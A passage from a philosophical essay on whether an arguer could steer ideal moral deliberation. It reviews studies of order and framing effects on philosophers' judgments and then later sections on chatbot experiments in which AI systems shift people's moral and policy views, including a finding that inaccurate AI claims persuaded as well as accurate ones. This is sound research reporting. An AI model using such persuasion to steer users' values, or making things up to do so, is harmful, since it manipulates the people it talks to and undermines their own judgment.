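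### Adding a speaker

None of these models includes anyone trying to bring about a particular verdict. Such an arguer would have little to do in the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model, because the person being simulated knows every argument from the beginning. The route affects the endpoint only when options tie, and the model breaks ties at random.

We can model an arguer by letting the web of arguments grow. In the trolley example with the weights 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, if the woman knows all the arguments at the start, she keeps Switch and rejects Principle, as before. Suppose instead that an arguer first shows her only that Principle implies Hostage and Bridge, and holds back the argument that it contradicts Switch. Her best theory then combines Principle with Switch, and she comes to accept all four sentences. When he reveals the contradiction, keeping Principle as her theory scores 0.956,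 against 0.906 for going back to the three judgments, so she keeps Principle and reverses Switch in the next step.

She started from the same state and heard the same valid arguments, but reached the opposite verdict on the trolley because one argument came late. She changes her mind because she has already accepted Principle when that argument arrives and would have to give it up. Unlike the deliberator in the tithing example, she doesn't give extra weight to whatever she heard last.

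The delay works only with some weights, though. With the original weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, she reverses Switch whether or not the argument is delayed, and the arguer could stop her only by hiding it for good. If moral truth lies in the best-scoring position, the delay doesn't matter with either set of weights. Once every argument is in, the best position depends on her initial commitments, her weights and the complete web, not on the order in which she learned it.

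A proper test would need a speaker who knows the start state, has a target verdict, and can foresee where each sequence of arguments leads. He could use only valid arguments, and the test would have to specify whether he must eventually disclose all of them. For each sentence, researchers could then check whether he can get the same person to endorse it on one run and reject it on another, and compare the results with runs where the arguments arrive in random order. They would also have to decide whether he may introduce new sentences. If he may, the topic is no longer finite, and the proof that reflection always stops no longer applies.

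## Experiments on order and framing in considered moral judgments

In the simulations, people who met moral cases in different orders often ended up with different views. Psychologists can look for the same effect in real people by randomly dividing them into two groups and showing each group the same cases in a different order. Nobody can deliberate twice from the same start state, but random groups are alike on average. So if the groups give different verdicts, some people would have answered differently had they seen the other order. Such a result supports premise 2 of the objection, that one start state can lead to opposite verdicts. It also gives premise 3 a little support, because anyone who knows about the effect can pick the order that favours the verdict they want.

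The most useful experiments on order and framing test people who have already thought a lot about the cases. If the subjects have never thought about them, a theorist can dismiss the effects as hasty reactions.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two cases, in random order, about a boxcar about to kill five people. One was Switch, as in the earlier trolley example. The other was either Push, which is like Bridge except that the victim is a hiker with a heavy backpack, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally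 good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 meaning neither good nor bad.

On average, participants rated Switch 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second, so reading one other case beforehand moved the average from the good side of the scale to the bad side. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second, and the average for Drop fell from 4.8 to 4.3. People who have just condemned pushing the hiker tend to condemn flipping the switch as well, perhaps to be consistent. But most people who have just approved of flipping the switch still don't approve of pushing, so the order also affects how many people see a moral difference between the two cases.

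| Share who gave both actions the same rating | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who read Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who read Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

Order seems to have affected the ethicists more than their colleagues, but this comparison included only 99 ethicists and the difference could be due to chance. Philosophers as a whole showed a slightly smaller order effect than non-philosophers, which could also be due to chance.

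The participants then read about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. They could choose a programme that would save 200 people for certain, or one with a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, so the safe programme meant 600 people would die. This tests for a *framing effect*, since only the wording differs. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the wording was about people dying, and 32% when it was about people being saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

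Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to reflect on other ways of describing the case and on arguments against their first inclination, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar case compared with 49. Reflection also changed their answers, since 39% of them gave the two boxcar actions the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But it didn't measurably reduce the effect of order or wording, though the sample was large enough to detect a fairly small reduction.

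A minute and a half is very short compared with ideal deliberation, which might take years and would include revisiting earlier verdicts. The philosophers' own reports are harder for a theorist to dismiss. About 77% said they already knew the trolley problem and the principle philosophers usually invoke to explain it, 40% said they had a stable opinion about them, and 20% claimed expertise. Order affected each of these groups at least as much as it affected other philosophers. Some of these people had presumably thought about such cases for much of their careers.

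### From cases to principles

An arguer who could change a philosopher's principles would gain much more than one who could change her rating of a single case, because she would apply the new principles to other cases. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) reports an earlier experiment that found signs that the order of cases could change principles. Participants judged the same cases, with only the order varied, and then said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine would explain why pushing the hiker is worse than flipping the switch.

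Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in a blog post about the results, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"*, that 62% of philosophers who read Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. The experiment also varied the order of two cases about moral luck, which concern whether a drunk driver who kills someone is worse than an equally drunk driver who gets home safely. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to draw distinctions, 70% of philosophers accepted the doctrine, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. For ethicists with PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel concludes that much of philosophers' skill in such cases lies in finding principles to justify verdicts they have reached for other reasons.

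The 2015 experiment did not replicate the effect on principles, with 59% of philosophers accepting the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. But it changed the 2012 design by leaving out the moral luck cases, putting the disaster cases before the question about the doctrine, and asking half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, which is too few to rule out a difference as large as the one found in 2012. Without the moral luck cases, the 2015 experiment also could not test the largest effect, the gap between 70% and 28%.

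There is good evidence that the order of cases affects philosophers' verdicts on some of them, but not that it affects the principles they accept. The choice of cases may affect those principles more than the order does. In 2015, 32% of the philosophers who had read Drop said that harming someone face to face was morally better than doing so in a less personal way, compared with 22% of those who had read Push.

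### The debate over expertise

One reply to such experiments, known as the *expertise defence*, is that we shouldn't distrust moral philosophers just because untrained people are easily swayed, as we don't distrust mathematicians just because untrained people have poor intuitions about infinity. Philosophers tend to think that training helps. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise.

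At least one result in the evidence against the defence did not hold up. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, gave 62 professional philosophers a story by Bernard Williams in which a captain about to execute twenty villagers offers to free the rest if a visitor shoots one of them. Among the philosophers, 36% said that shooting was obligatory when the visitor was "you", but only 9% did when the visitor was "Jim". Undergraduates showed the opposite pattern, with 19% for "you" and 53% for "Jim".

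Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested five framing effects on ethicists and laypeople in a larger experiment. They concluded that the difference between judgments about "you" and judgments about a third person is probably not real in either group, and they mention another failed attempt to reproduce it.

Across all five tests combined, framing affected both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for the ethicists, but not significantly so. By a strict statistical standard, the only individual effect on the ethicists was the one about people dying or being saved. Laypeople were also swayed in a case in which a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Their answers depended on whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the fisherman, and the ethicists' answers did not. Horvath and Wiegmann later accepted, however,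 that this result would not survive a correction for running five tests at once. They also report that other researchers have confirmed the order effects in philosophers, and have found that adding an irrelevant option to a dilemma changes philosophers' answers.

Training may therefore protect people from some effects, but nobody can tell which ones without testing. This is not enough to support the expertise defence, or a theorist's hope that greater skill in moral reasoning would make the route irrelevant.

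### How many verdicts depend on order

How much an arguer could do by choosing the order or wording depends on how many people's verdicts change with it. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, estimates this from the difference in approval between two framings. If 90% of people approve of an action under one framing and 20% under the other, the framing determines the verdict for about 70 people in 100. She applied this method to the published experiments that had found an effect and calculated that, on average, about 80% of people would have given the same verdict under the other framing. That average implies a difference of about 20 points, which is close to the 21-point difference in the shares who rated Push and Switch alike but well below the 47-point difference among philosophers in the disaster cases. Demaree-Cotton excluded earlier experiments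 on disaster cases because they ask people which option they would choose, not which is morally right.

These estimates are minimums because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. If one order moved 31 people in 100 towards a verdict and 10 away from it, the groups would differ by only 21 points, although 41 people would have changed their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparisons between separate groups can't accurately measure the extent of framing effects, and that researchers also need to test the same people under both framings.

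People also change their verdicts when the presentation stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six life-and-death dilemmas, then asked them again about a week later in the same order. On average, 14% of the verdicts on a dilemma switched between saying that the person should act and saying that they should not. The share ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Most of these changes don't seem to have come from further thought. People who said that thinking or discussion had changed their minds accounted for less than a fifth of the switches, and people who had switched once were more likely to switch again in a third round.

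Some of these changes may be due to carelessness, since people answering an online survey have little reason to take each question seriously. If not all of them are, they are a problem for the theory that the verdict that counts is the one a person would reach if left alone, because some people left alone for a week reach a different verdict. But the arguer can't exploit these changes, because nobody can predict them, whereas he can exploit order effects, which are predictable at least for groups.

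An arguer could also combine several effects. If three framings each independently determined a fifth of people's verdicts, about half of all verdicts would depend on at least one of them (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). Demaree-Cotton considers this possibility and points out that nobody had studied how framings interact. The 2012 experiment weakly suggests that combined effects can be larger. Reordering two pairs of cases moved philosophers' acceptance of the doctrine of double effect by 42 points, compared with 16 points for reordering the boxcar pair. However, a simpler version of the 42-point finding failed to replicate.

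Other evidence suggests that order works mainly in one direction. In *Order effects in moral judgment*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) argue that order affects judgments only about actions that people normally find acceptable, and only when an action they find unacceptable comes just before. According to Demaree-Cotton's summary of their data, 32% of participants said that a man should not divert the trolley (Switch) when they read the more agreeable cases first, and 68% said so when they read the less agreeable ones first. For pushing someone off a footbridge (Push), 76% and 80% said he should not. Each group had only 25 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but the much larger 2015 experiment also found that order changed judgments about Switch far more than judgments about Push.

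Someone who controls only the order can therefore make flipping the switch look worse, but he has little power to make pushing look acceptable. He can predict how a group will lean, but he can't be sure how any particular person will judge. A controlling arguer has to be able to lead the same deliberator to either verdict. Demaree-Cotton expects framing to matter even less for ordinary moral questions on which people have strong opinions, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child. Research outside ethics supports her by showing that framing effects shrink when people hold an attitude strongly, though she acknowledges that this still needs to be tested for moral judgments.

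### Whether order effects are mistakes

Some of these shifts may be reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. On that reading, the two descriptions offer different prospects, and it makes sense to gamble only in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts should know the numbers are meant to be exact. They add that if Mandel were right, wording should matter as much in the second disaster case as in the first. Instead, people's choices moved closer to an even split after they had seen a similar case with the opposite wording.

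People might also learn something from the order of the cases. Commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Sam Rickless suggested that reading Switch first draws attention to the fact that the person only diverts an existing threat, while reading Push first draws attention to the fact that he acts and someone dies. Both facts are true of Switch. A deliberator who kept both in mind might stop being affected by which one she noticed first. On this interpretation, the experiments record people's judgments before they have finished thinking about the case.

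Another commenter, Jeremy Pierce, objected that looking for principles that fit one's verdicts about cases is how ethics should be done. Schwitzgebel answered that the principles are suspect when philosophers accept them partly because of factors they would not endorse.

A constitutive theorist can't say that the order of the cases led people away from an independent truth, but she can say, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman do, that an influence is a bias if the people affected would not accept it as legitimate on reflection. Hardly anyone would say that reading about pushing first makes flipping the switch worse. But this test doesn't determine which verdict to keep. Someone who read Switch first and someone who read Push first can both disown the influence of order and still have different verdicts, with no reason yet to prefer either.

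Michael Otsuka, also commenting on the post, wondered whether philosophers accept diverting a trolley onto a track that loops back towards the five only because the profession first encountered that case alongside the ordinary switch case. When he showed students the footbridge case first and then a looping variant, most of those who gave an opinion thought that killing the one was wrong in both. If he is right, the order of publication may have influenced the opinions of a whole field without any arguer choosing it. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman saw no strong link between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend.

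Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, doubts that the experiments measure considered judgments. Philosophers already have views about these famous cases, so we should expect them to repeat their earlier answers. Those who don't may be giving a passing reaction. John Rawls proposed in 1951 that a considered judgment must be confident and stable over time, and must concern a case that is not especially difficult and is likely to arise in ordinary life. Few people ever have to decide whether to divert a boxcar, so judgments about that case don't meet the last condition.

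However, the philosophers who claimed a stable opinion would presumably have called their verdicts considered, and order affected them just as much as it affected the others. Rini accepts that it would be a problem if philosophers could not tell when they had reached a considered judgment. Excluding unstable verdicts may also leave reflection with too little to work from. Folke Tersman saw the same drawback in setting aside disputed verdicts.

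The experimenters also did not explain the effect to participants and ask them to think again, as an ideal deliberator presumably would. When a reader of the blog suggested trying this, Schwitzgebel said he didn't know whether the explanation would weaken the effect or strengthen it by making people more anxious to be consistent.

### Defending an answer one did not give

An experimenter may be able to get someone to argue for a view she has just rejected, even without changing her mind through order or wording. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a 9-point scale. One statement was that governments ought to forbid large-scale email surveillance as a means of fighting crime and terrorism. The survey was on a clipboard, and when participants turned the first page over, a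 slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back. This exposed statements with the opposite meaning next to the participants' original ratings. The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

Participants detected only 47% of the reversals, even counting those they mentioned only afterwards, when they said that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversal, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. People who said that they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals. Participants with more extreme ratings noticed them more often, but still missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. The effect may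 extend to how people see themselves. In *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback about people's own political answers made them see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for a moment.

Some of the participants may have noticed the switch but been too polite to mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 64 people choose between pairs of photographs or faces on a screen. The researchers sometimes showed participants the picture they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants' pupils widened when they saw a swapped picture, whether or not they mentioned the swap, and some later admitted that they had noticed and kept quiet. The researchers conclude that people often detect the switch but hesitate to report it.

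They didn't test moral views, and some of their comparisons involved very few people. Hall and colleagues had also tried to make it easy to object, by saying they had no moral agenda and by asking participants several times afterwards whether anything had seemed odd. But if the people in the park were also just going along with the experimenter, their moral views may never have changed.

Even if the blindness is real, a controlling arguer isn't permitted to exploit it, because the trick involves lying to people about what they said. But it does weaken one reason a theorist might have for trusting a deliberator's conclusion, which is that she can explain it and defend it with reasons she finds convincing. If people can do the same for an answer that someone else put on the page, her fluent defence of tithing is poor evidence that her own deliberation led her to it.

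## Experiments on how far arguments and AI advisers move moral views

Changing the order or wording of cases gives a person no new reason to change her mind. A controlling arguer could also give her arguments and answer her objections. Psychologists can test something like this arguer with chatbots, which can argue with hundreds of people for whichever side the experimenters choose.

### One chatbot for duties and one for consequences

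In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. One argued from duties, on the view that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm. The other argued from consequences, on the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed every dilemma with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

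In every dilemma, participants judge whether a harmful act is appropriate. In ten of them, the act does enough good that consequences favor it while duty opposes it. In the other ten, a similar act does so little good that both count against it. The researchers needed both kinds because someone who approves of killing one person to save several might care a great deal about saving lives, or might have only a weak objection to killing.

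*Process dissociation*, which the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, scores these two inclinations separately. It assumes that a person goes by consequences in some share of cases, C. In the remaining cases she rejects the harm out of duty with probability D, and otherwise accepts it. She should then reject the harm in this share of each kind of dilemma:

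- where duty and consequences agree: C + (1 − C) × D
- where they conflict: (1 − C) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C, and dividing the second line by 1 − C gives D.

Suppose a woman rejects the harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where duty and consequences agree, and in six of the ten where they conflict. Her C is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her D is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. A man rejects the harm in five of the dilemmas where they agree and two where they conflict. His C is also 0.3, but his D is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. On this method, they care about consequences equally, and he cares less about duty. Someone who looked only at the conflicts would think he cared far more about consequences than she does, because he accepts eight of those harms and she accepts four.

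The table gives average scores, standardised so that 0 is about the average over all three sessions and 1 is about one standard deviation above it.

| Score and chatbot | Before | During the chatbot session | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty score, duty chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty score, consequences chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences score, duty chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
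| Consequences score, consequences chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Psychologists often express the gap between two groups as *d*, the difference between their averages divided by the typical spread within a group. In the chatbot session, *d* was 0.90 for duty and 0.98 for consequences. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.90 means that a random person who talked to the duty chatbot has a higher duty score than a random person who talked to the other chatbot about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The corresponding figure for consequences is about 76%. Two weeks later, the gaps had shrunk to *d* = 0.53 for duty (65%) and *d* = 0.73 for consequences (70%).

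Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments, because the gaps lasted. But people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so a participant who remembered judging a particular harm justified could repeat that verdict without having changed her principles. The researchers thought two weeks was long enough to limit this, though 20 vivid stories about killing people may be fairly easy to remember.

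### From dilemmas to laws

A second study, with 274 Americans, tested whether the influence carried over to questions the chatbots had not discussed. A control group judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, people who talked to the duty chatbot scored higher on duty (d = 0.77) and lower on consequences (d = −0.75). People who talked to the consequences chatbot scored higher on consequences (d = 0.67) and about the same on duty.

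Everyone then rated 11 new policies that their local government might adopt. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much each chatbot had changed support for a policy by changing people's moral inclinations. By raising duty scores, the duty chatbot reduced people's willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies and their agreement with ten of them. Most of these reductions were between 0.2 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The consequences chatbot did not significantly change support for any policy in this way.

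These estimates are less certain than the changes in the scores. Random assignment supports the chatbot's effect on duty scores, but the estimates also assume that duty scores influence policy views, and the correlation between the two might have another cause.

If the estimates are right, this kind of influence is imprecise. The policies included full freedom to have an abortion, a ban on private gun ownership, mass surveillance, and torture in interrogating terrorists. The duty chatbot lowered support for all of them. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a stronger sense of duty makes people reluctant to endorse any change that might involve them in wrongdoing. An arguer who used this chatbot to get someone to accept abortion rights and reject torture would have achieved only the second. Arguing from consequences had no detectable effect on support for torturing terrorists, although one might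 expect it to make torture more acceptable.

### Arguing against a verdict just given

A chatbot can also argue against a particular verdict. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 about the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. Each participant then watched a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against the answer they had just given. GPT-4o had written these texts in advance, so everyone who gave the same answer saw the same arguments. Participants read the text aloud and judged the dilemma again.

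| Share who reversed their verdict | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 23% | 32% |
| Older adults | 39% | 41% |
| Everyone | 32% | 37% |

The difference in reversals between the age groups could be due to chance. People were more likely to reverse a verdict if they had found it difficult and, in the switch case, also if they had felt less confident about it. Their general trust in AI had no measurable effect on reversals.

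Order effects do little to make pushing a man to his death seem acceptable. But after reading one page of argument, at least 13 of the 95 people who had disapproved of pushing the man in the footbridge case came to approve of it, since 48 people reversed their verdicts and only 35 had approved to begin with.

The experiment had no group that heard the same case from a person, so we can't tell whether the AI made it more persuasive. Other evidence suggests that it may not have. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that AI and human advisers were equally persuasive about everyday moral dilemmas, although people rated the humans as more trustworthy. They also found that an AI adviser that gave good reasons was no more persuasive than one that gave none, while absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Some people who change their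 minds may therefore be deferring to the adviser more than following an argument, and an account of ideal deliberation might not count such changes.

Tamura and colleagues also had no comparison group that simply answered twice. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment, 14% of verdicts switched within a week without any argument, so some of the reversals in Tamura and colleagues' study may have been noise. Participants may have reversed other answers out of politeness, since an experimenter reminded them of their answers and then played a video explaining what was wrong with those answers.

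In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. A chatbot then spent five minutes arguing that an act was less bad than the participant thought if they had rated it above 5, or worse if they had rated it below 5. The study also included conversations on neutral topics for comparison. After the chatbot's arguments, the high ratings fell on average from 7.49 to 7.10 and the low ones rose from 3.19 to 4.44. Two weeks later they were 6.97 and 4.67, while the ratings of acts that participants hadn't discussed had barely changed.

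These shifts count as large by the usual statistical standards, but both averages stayed on their original side of the midpoint. The chatbot also always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. Ratings of the undiscussed acts can't rule out this drift by themselves, because high and low ratings would drift in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out. But the chatbot never tried to make a harsh judge harsher, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have moved the same rating in either direction.

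### Fifty minutes on the ethics of eating meat

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied 1,143 students at a Californian university. About half read a short article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms, and discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. The rest did the same with an article by Peter Singer arguing that people should give money to charity instead of spending it on luxuries.

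About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The share of their larger campus purchases that contained meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards, while the other students' share stayed at 52%. Schwitzgebel had predicted that the class would have no detectable effect on what students bought.

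The effect on opinion varied by teaching assistant, with agreement that eating such meat is unethical ranging from 27% among students of the least persuasive one to 59% among students of the most persuasive. All the teaching assistants who taught the meat classes were vegetarians, and some told their students so. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspects that this sort of social influence mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors give reason a larger role.

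Singer's article about luxuries makes much the same case that an arguer would make for the tithing claim, but it seems to have failed to persuade students. Those who read it were slightly less inclined to avoid spending large sums on luxuries than those who read about meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that Singer's readers may have resented the challenge or better understood how much they would have to give up. Whatever the reason, an arguer would have been wrong to assume that a good argument for giving would make these students more willing to give.

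A follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), used teaching assistants with a variety of diets. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% after it. A film with footage from factory farms made no detectable difference to opinions. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51% to 42%, but stayed constant among students who hadn't taken the class.

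It isn't clear how long such changes last. In a similar experiment with economics students, summarised by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, meat purchases fell by about four percentage points but returned to roughly their old level by the end of the academic year. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined 41 studies of attempts to change what people eat, with about 87,000 participants, and the average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random treated person eats less meat than a random untreated person about 52% of the time.

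For an ideal-deliberation account, though, the moral views students endorse matter more than what they eat. The two were only weakly related in the first experiment, so the small effects on diet may understate how far people's moral views can move.

### AI persuaders against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI persuasion on a much larger scale than these chatbot experiments, though its questions were more political than purely moral. It covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, and most of the conversations were about ten British policy proposals. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both much newer than GPT-4o. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

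A conversation with an AI raised agreement with a proposal by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something neutral. The debaters raised it by about 8 points, or 10 after practising against the same AI. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. In this respect people resemble the deliberator who averages all the arguments she has heard, so that an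 arguer can move her by finding more arguments for his side.

Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. Most ideal-deliberation accounts forbid lying, but an arguer with enough true things to say might be almost as persuasive without lying.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Tailoring arguments to the listener may not add much. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that, in large experiments published in 2025, persuasion came mainly from the factual richness of the replies, not from personalisation or the size of the model. Studies of personalisation conflict, and at least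 one found only small effects.

### How far this is from control

These experiments support part of the objection, but none shows an arguer bringing the same person to whichever verdict the arguer chooses, even within a limited range.

The difference between the two groups that Lyu and colleagues compared supports premise 2, that one start state can lead to opposite verdicts. It is stronger support than the order effects provide, because the participants were responding to reasons. It also suggests that an arguer can choose which way a group will lean.

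But moving people in two opposite directions doesn't show that a chatbot could lead anyone to any set of verdicts. Twenty yes-or-no verdicts can be combined in more than a million ways (2²⁰). Many of these combinations would be inconsistent, but the two chatbots tried to move people towards only two of them. The experiment didn't test whether a chatbot could lead someone to approve of the harm in one chosen dilemma and reject it in the other nineteen.

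We also can't infer much about any particular person from an average. Most people in the trolley experiment kept their verdicts, and 52% of the opponents who faced the best AI persuaders did not become supporters. The objection applies to one deliberator at a time, so it could succeed for someone who is easily moved and fail for someone who isn't. The arguer would also have to know which of them he was talking to. If he were finding routes that suited each person's start state, we would expect personalisation to help him more than it seems to.

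The experimenters often chose questions on which they expected people to change their views. Teng and colleagues picked acts that people had rated as moderately wrong, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues picked meat partly because students' opinions about it seemed unstable. The debaters picked the policy proposals they thought they could defend most persuasively, and nobody argued for the opposite side. The results are therefore weak evidence of how far an arguer could shift a firm conviction, such as the belief that torturing people for amusement is wrong.

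No one reached an endpoint either, since a view that fades within a year isn't settled. A constitutive theorist might find that somewhat reassuring. But people may have returned to their old opinions because they forgot the arguments, which an ideal deliberator wouldn't do. She might also be easier to persuade than the people in these experiments, some of whom probably kept their views by ignoring a good argument.

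The experiments also don't set an upper limit on persuasion. GPT-4o, which Lyu and colleagues used, was much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the newer models Hackenburg and colleagues tested had only about 15 minutes with each person. Nobody has measured what a stronger model could do over months of conversation, when it could renew effects before they faded and learn which arguments work on a particular person. But persuasiveness won't necessarily increase as much as capability. If more capable models are more persuasive mainly because they can offer more facts, how much people are willing to read will limit that advantage.

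## Humean and Kantian constructivism on whether changed attitudes change moral truth

None of the persuaders in those experiments overturned one of a person's central convictions. Suppose one could. Clara has given a tenth of her income to strangers abroad for twenty years, most of it to a clinic that would close without her money. An arguer then talks with her every week for a year and never tells her anything false. By the end she cares only about how her own life goes. She has stopped giving, and however long she thinks about it, she finds no conflict among her attitudes.

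Humean constructivists hold that the arguer may have removed Clara's reason to give along with the values it depended on, while Kantian constructivists hold that he can only have misled her about what morality requires of every rational agent.

### What follows from a person's values

Sharon Street, the leading Humean constructivist, thinks creatures construct value by valuing things. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes her 2008 definition, on which something is a reason for a person to act if, and because, the judgment that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" her other judgments about reasons. Street's example is Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. On this definition, Ann has a reason to buy one, because it would help her add up her counts. Street can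 say this without sharing Ann's enthusiasm, because Ann is wrong about what her own values require.

Street distinguishes what follows from a person's values from what that person would conclude after deliberating. She compares these to two explanations of why a baseball player who slides into second base is safe. One is that an ideal umpire would call him safe, and the other is that it follows from the rules of baseball and what happened on the field. Street prefers the second. A clever speaker might talk an umpire into a bad call, but that wouldn't change what follows from the rules. Similarly, an arguer who merely confuses Clara about what her values require doesn't change her reasons. The routes her deliberation might take therefore matter less to Street than to a theorist who appeals to what Clara would endorse. But an arguer may be able to change Clara's values, as a league can change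 its rules, and that could change her reasons.

### A semantics for "ought"

Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, try to define "follows from" precisely. They think Street slightly misdescribes Ann's case. Ann deliberates about grass and calculators, not about her own reasons, so she concludes with a plan, *to buy a calculator*, rather than the claim that she has reason to buy one. On their definition, "Ann ought to buy a calculator" is true if her plans and beliefs together entail that plan, meaning that she buys a calculator in every possible world where all her beliefs are true and all her plans succeed.

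Before she meets the arguer, Clara's attitudes include:

- the plan to keep the clinic open
- the belief that it will close unless she gives a tenth of her income
- the belief that she is able to give that much.

In every world where these beliefs are true and the plan succeeds, she gives a tenth. So "Clara ought to give a tenth" is true, and it would be true even if she had never put the three together. If she drops the plan, there are worlds where all her remaining beliefs are true and all her remaining plans succeed, but she spends the money on a boat. The sentence is then no longer true. (Schwartz and Velasco define only "ought" and "has reason to", and leave "right" and "wrong" for another occasion. A constructivist about morality would still have to explain which of these oughts are moral ones.)

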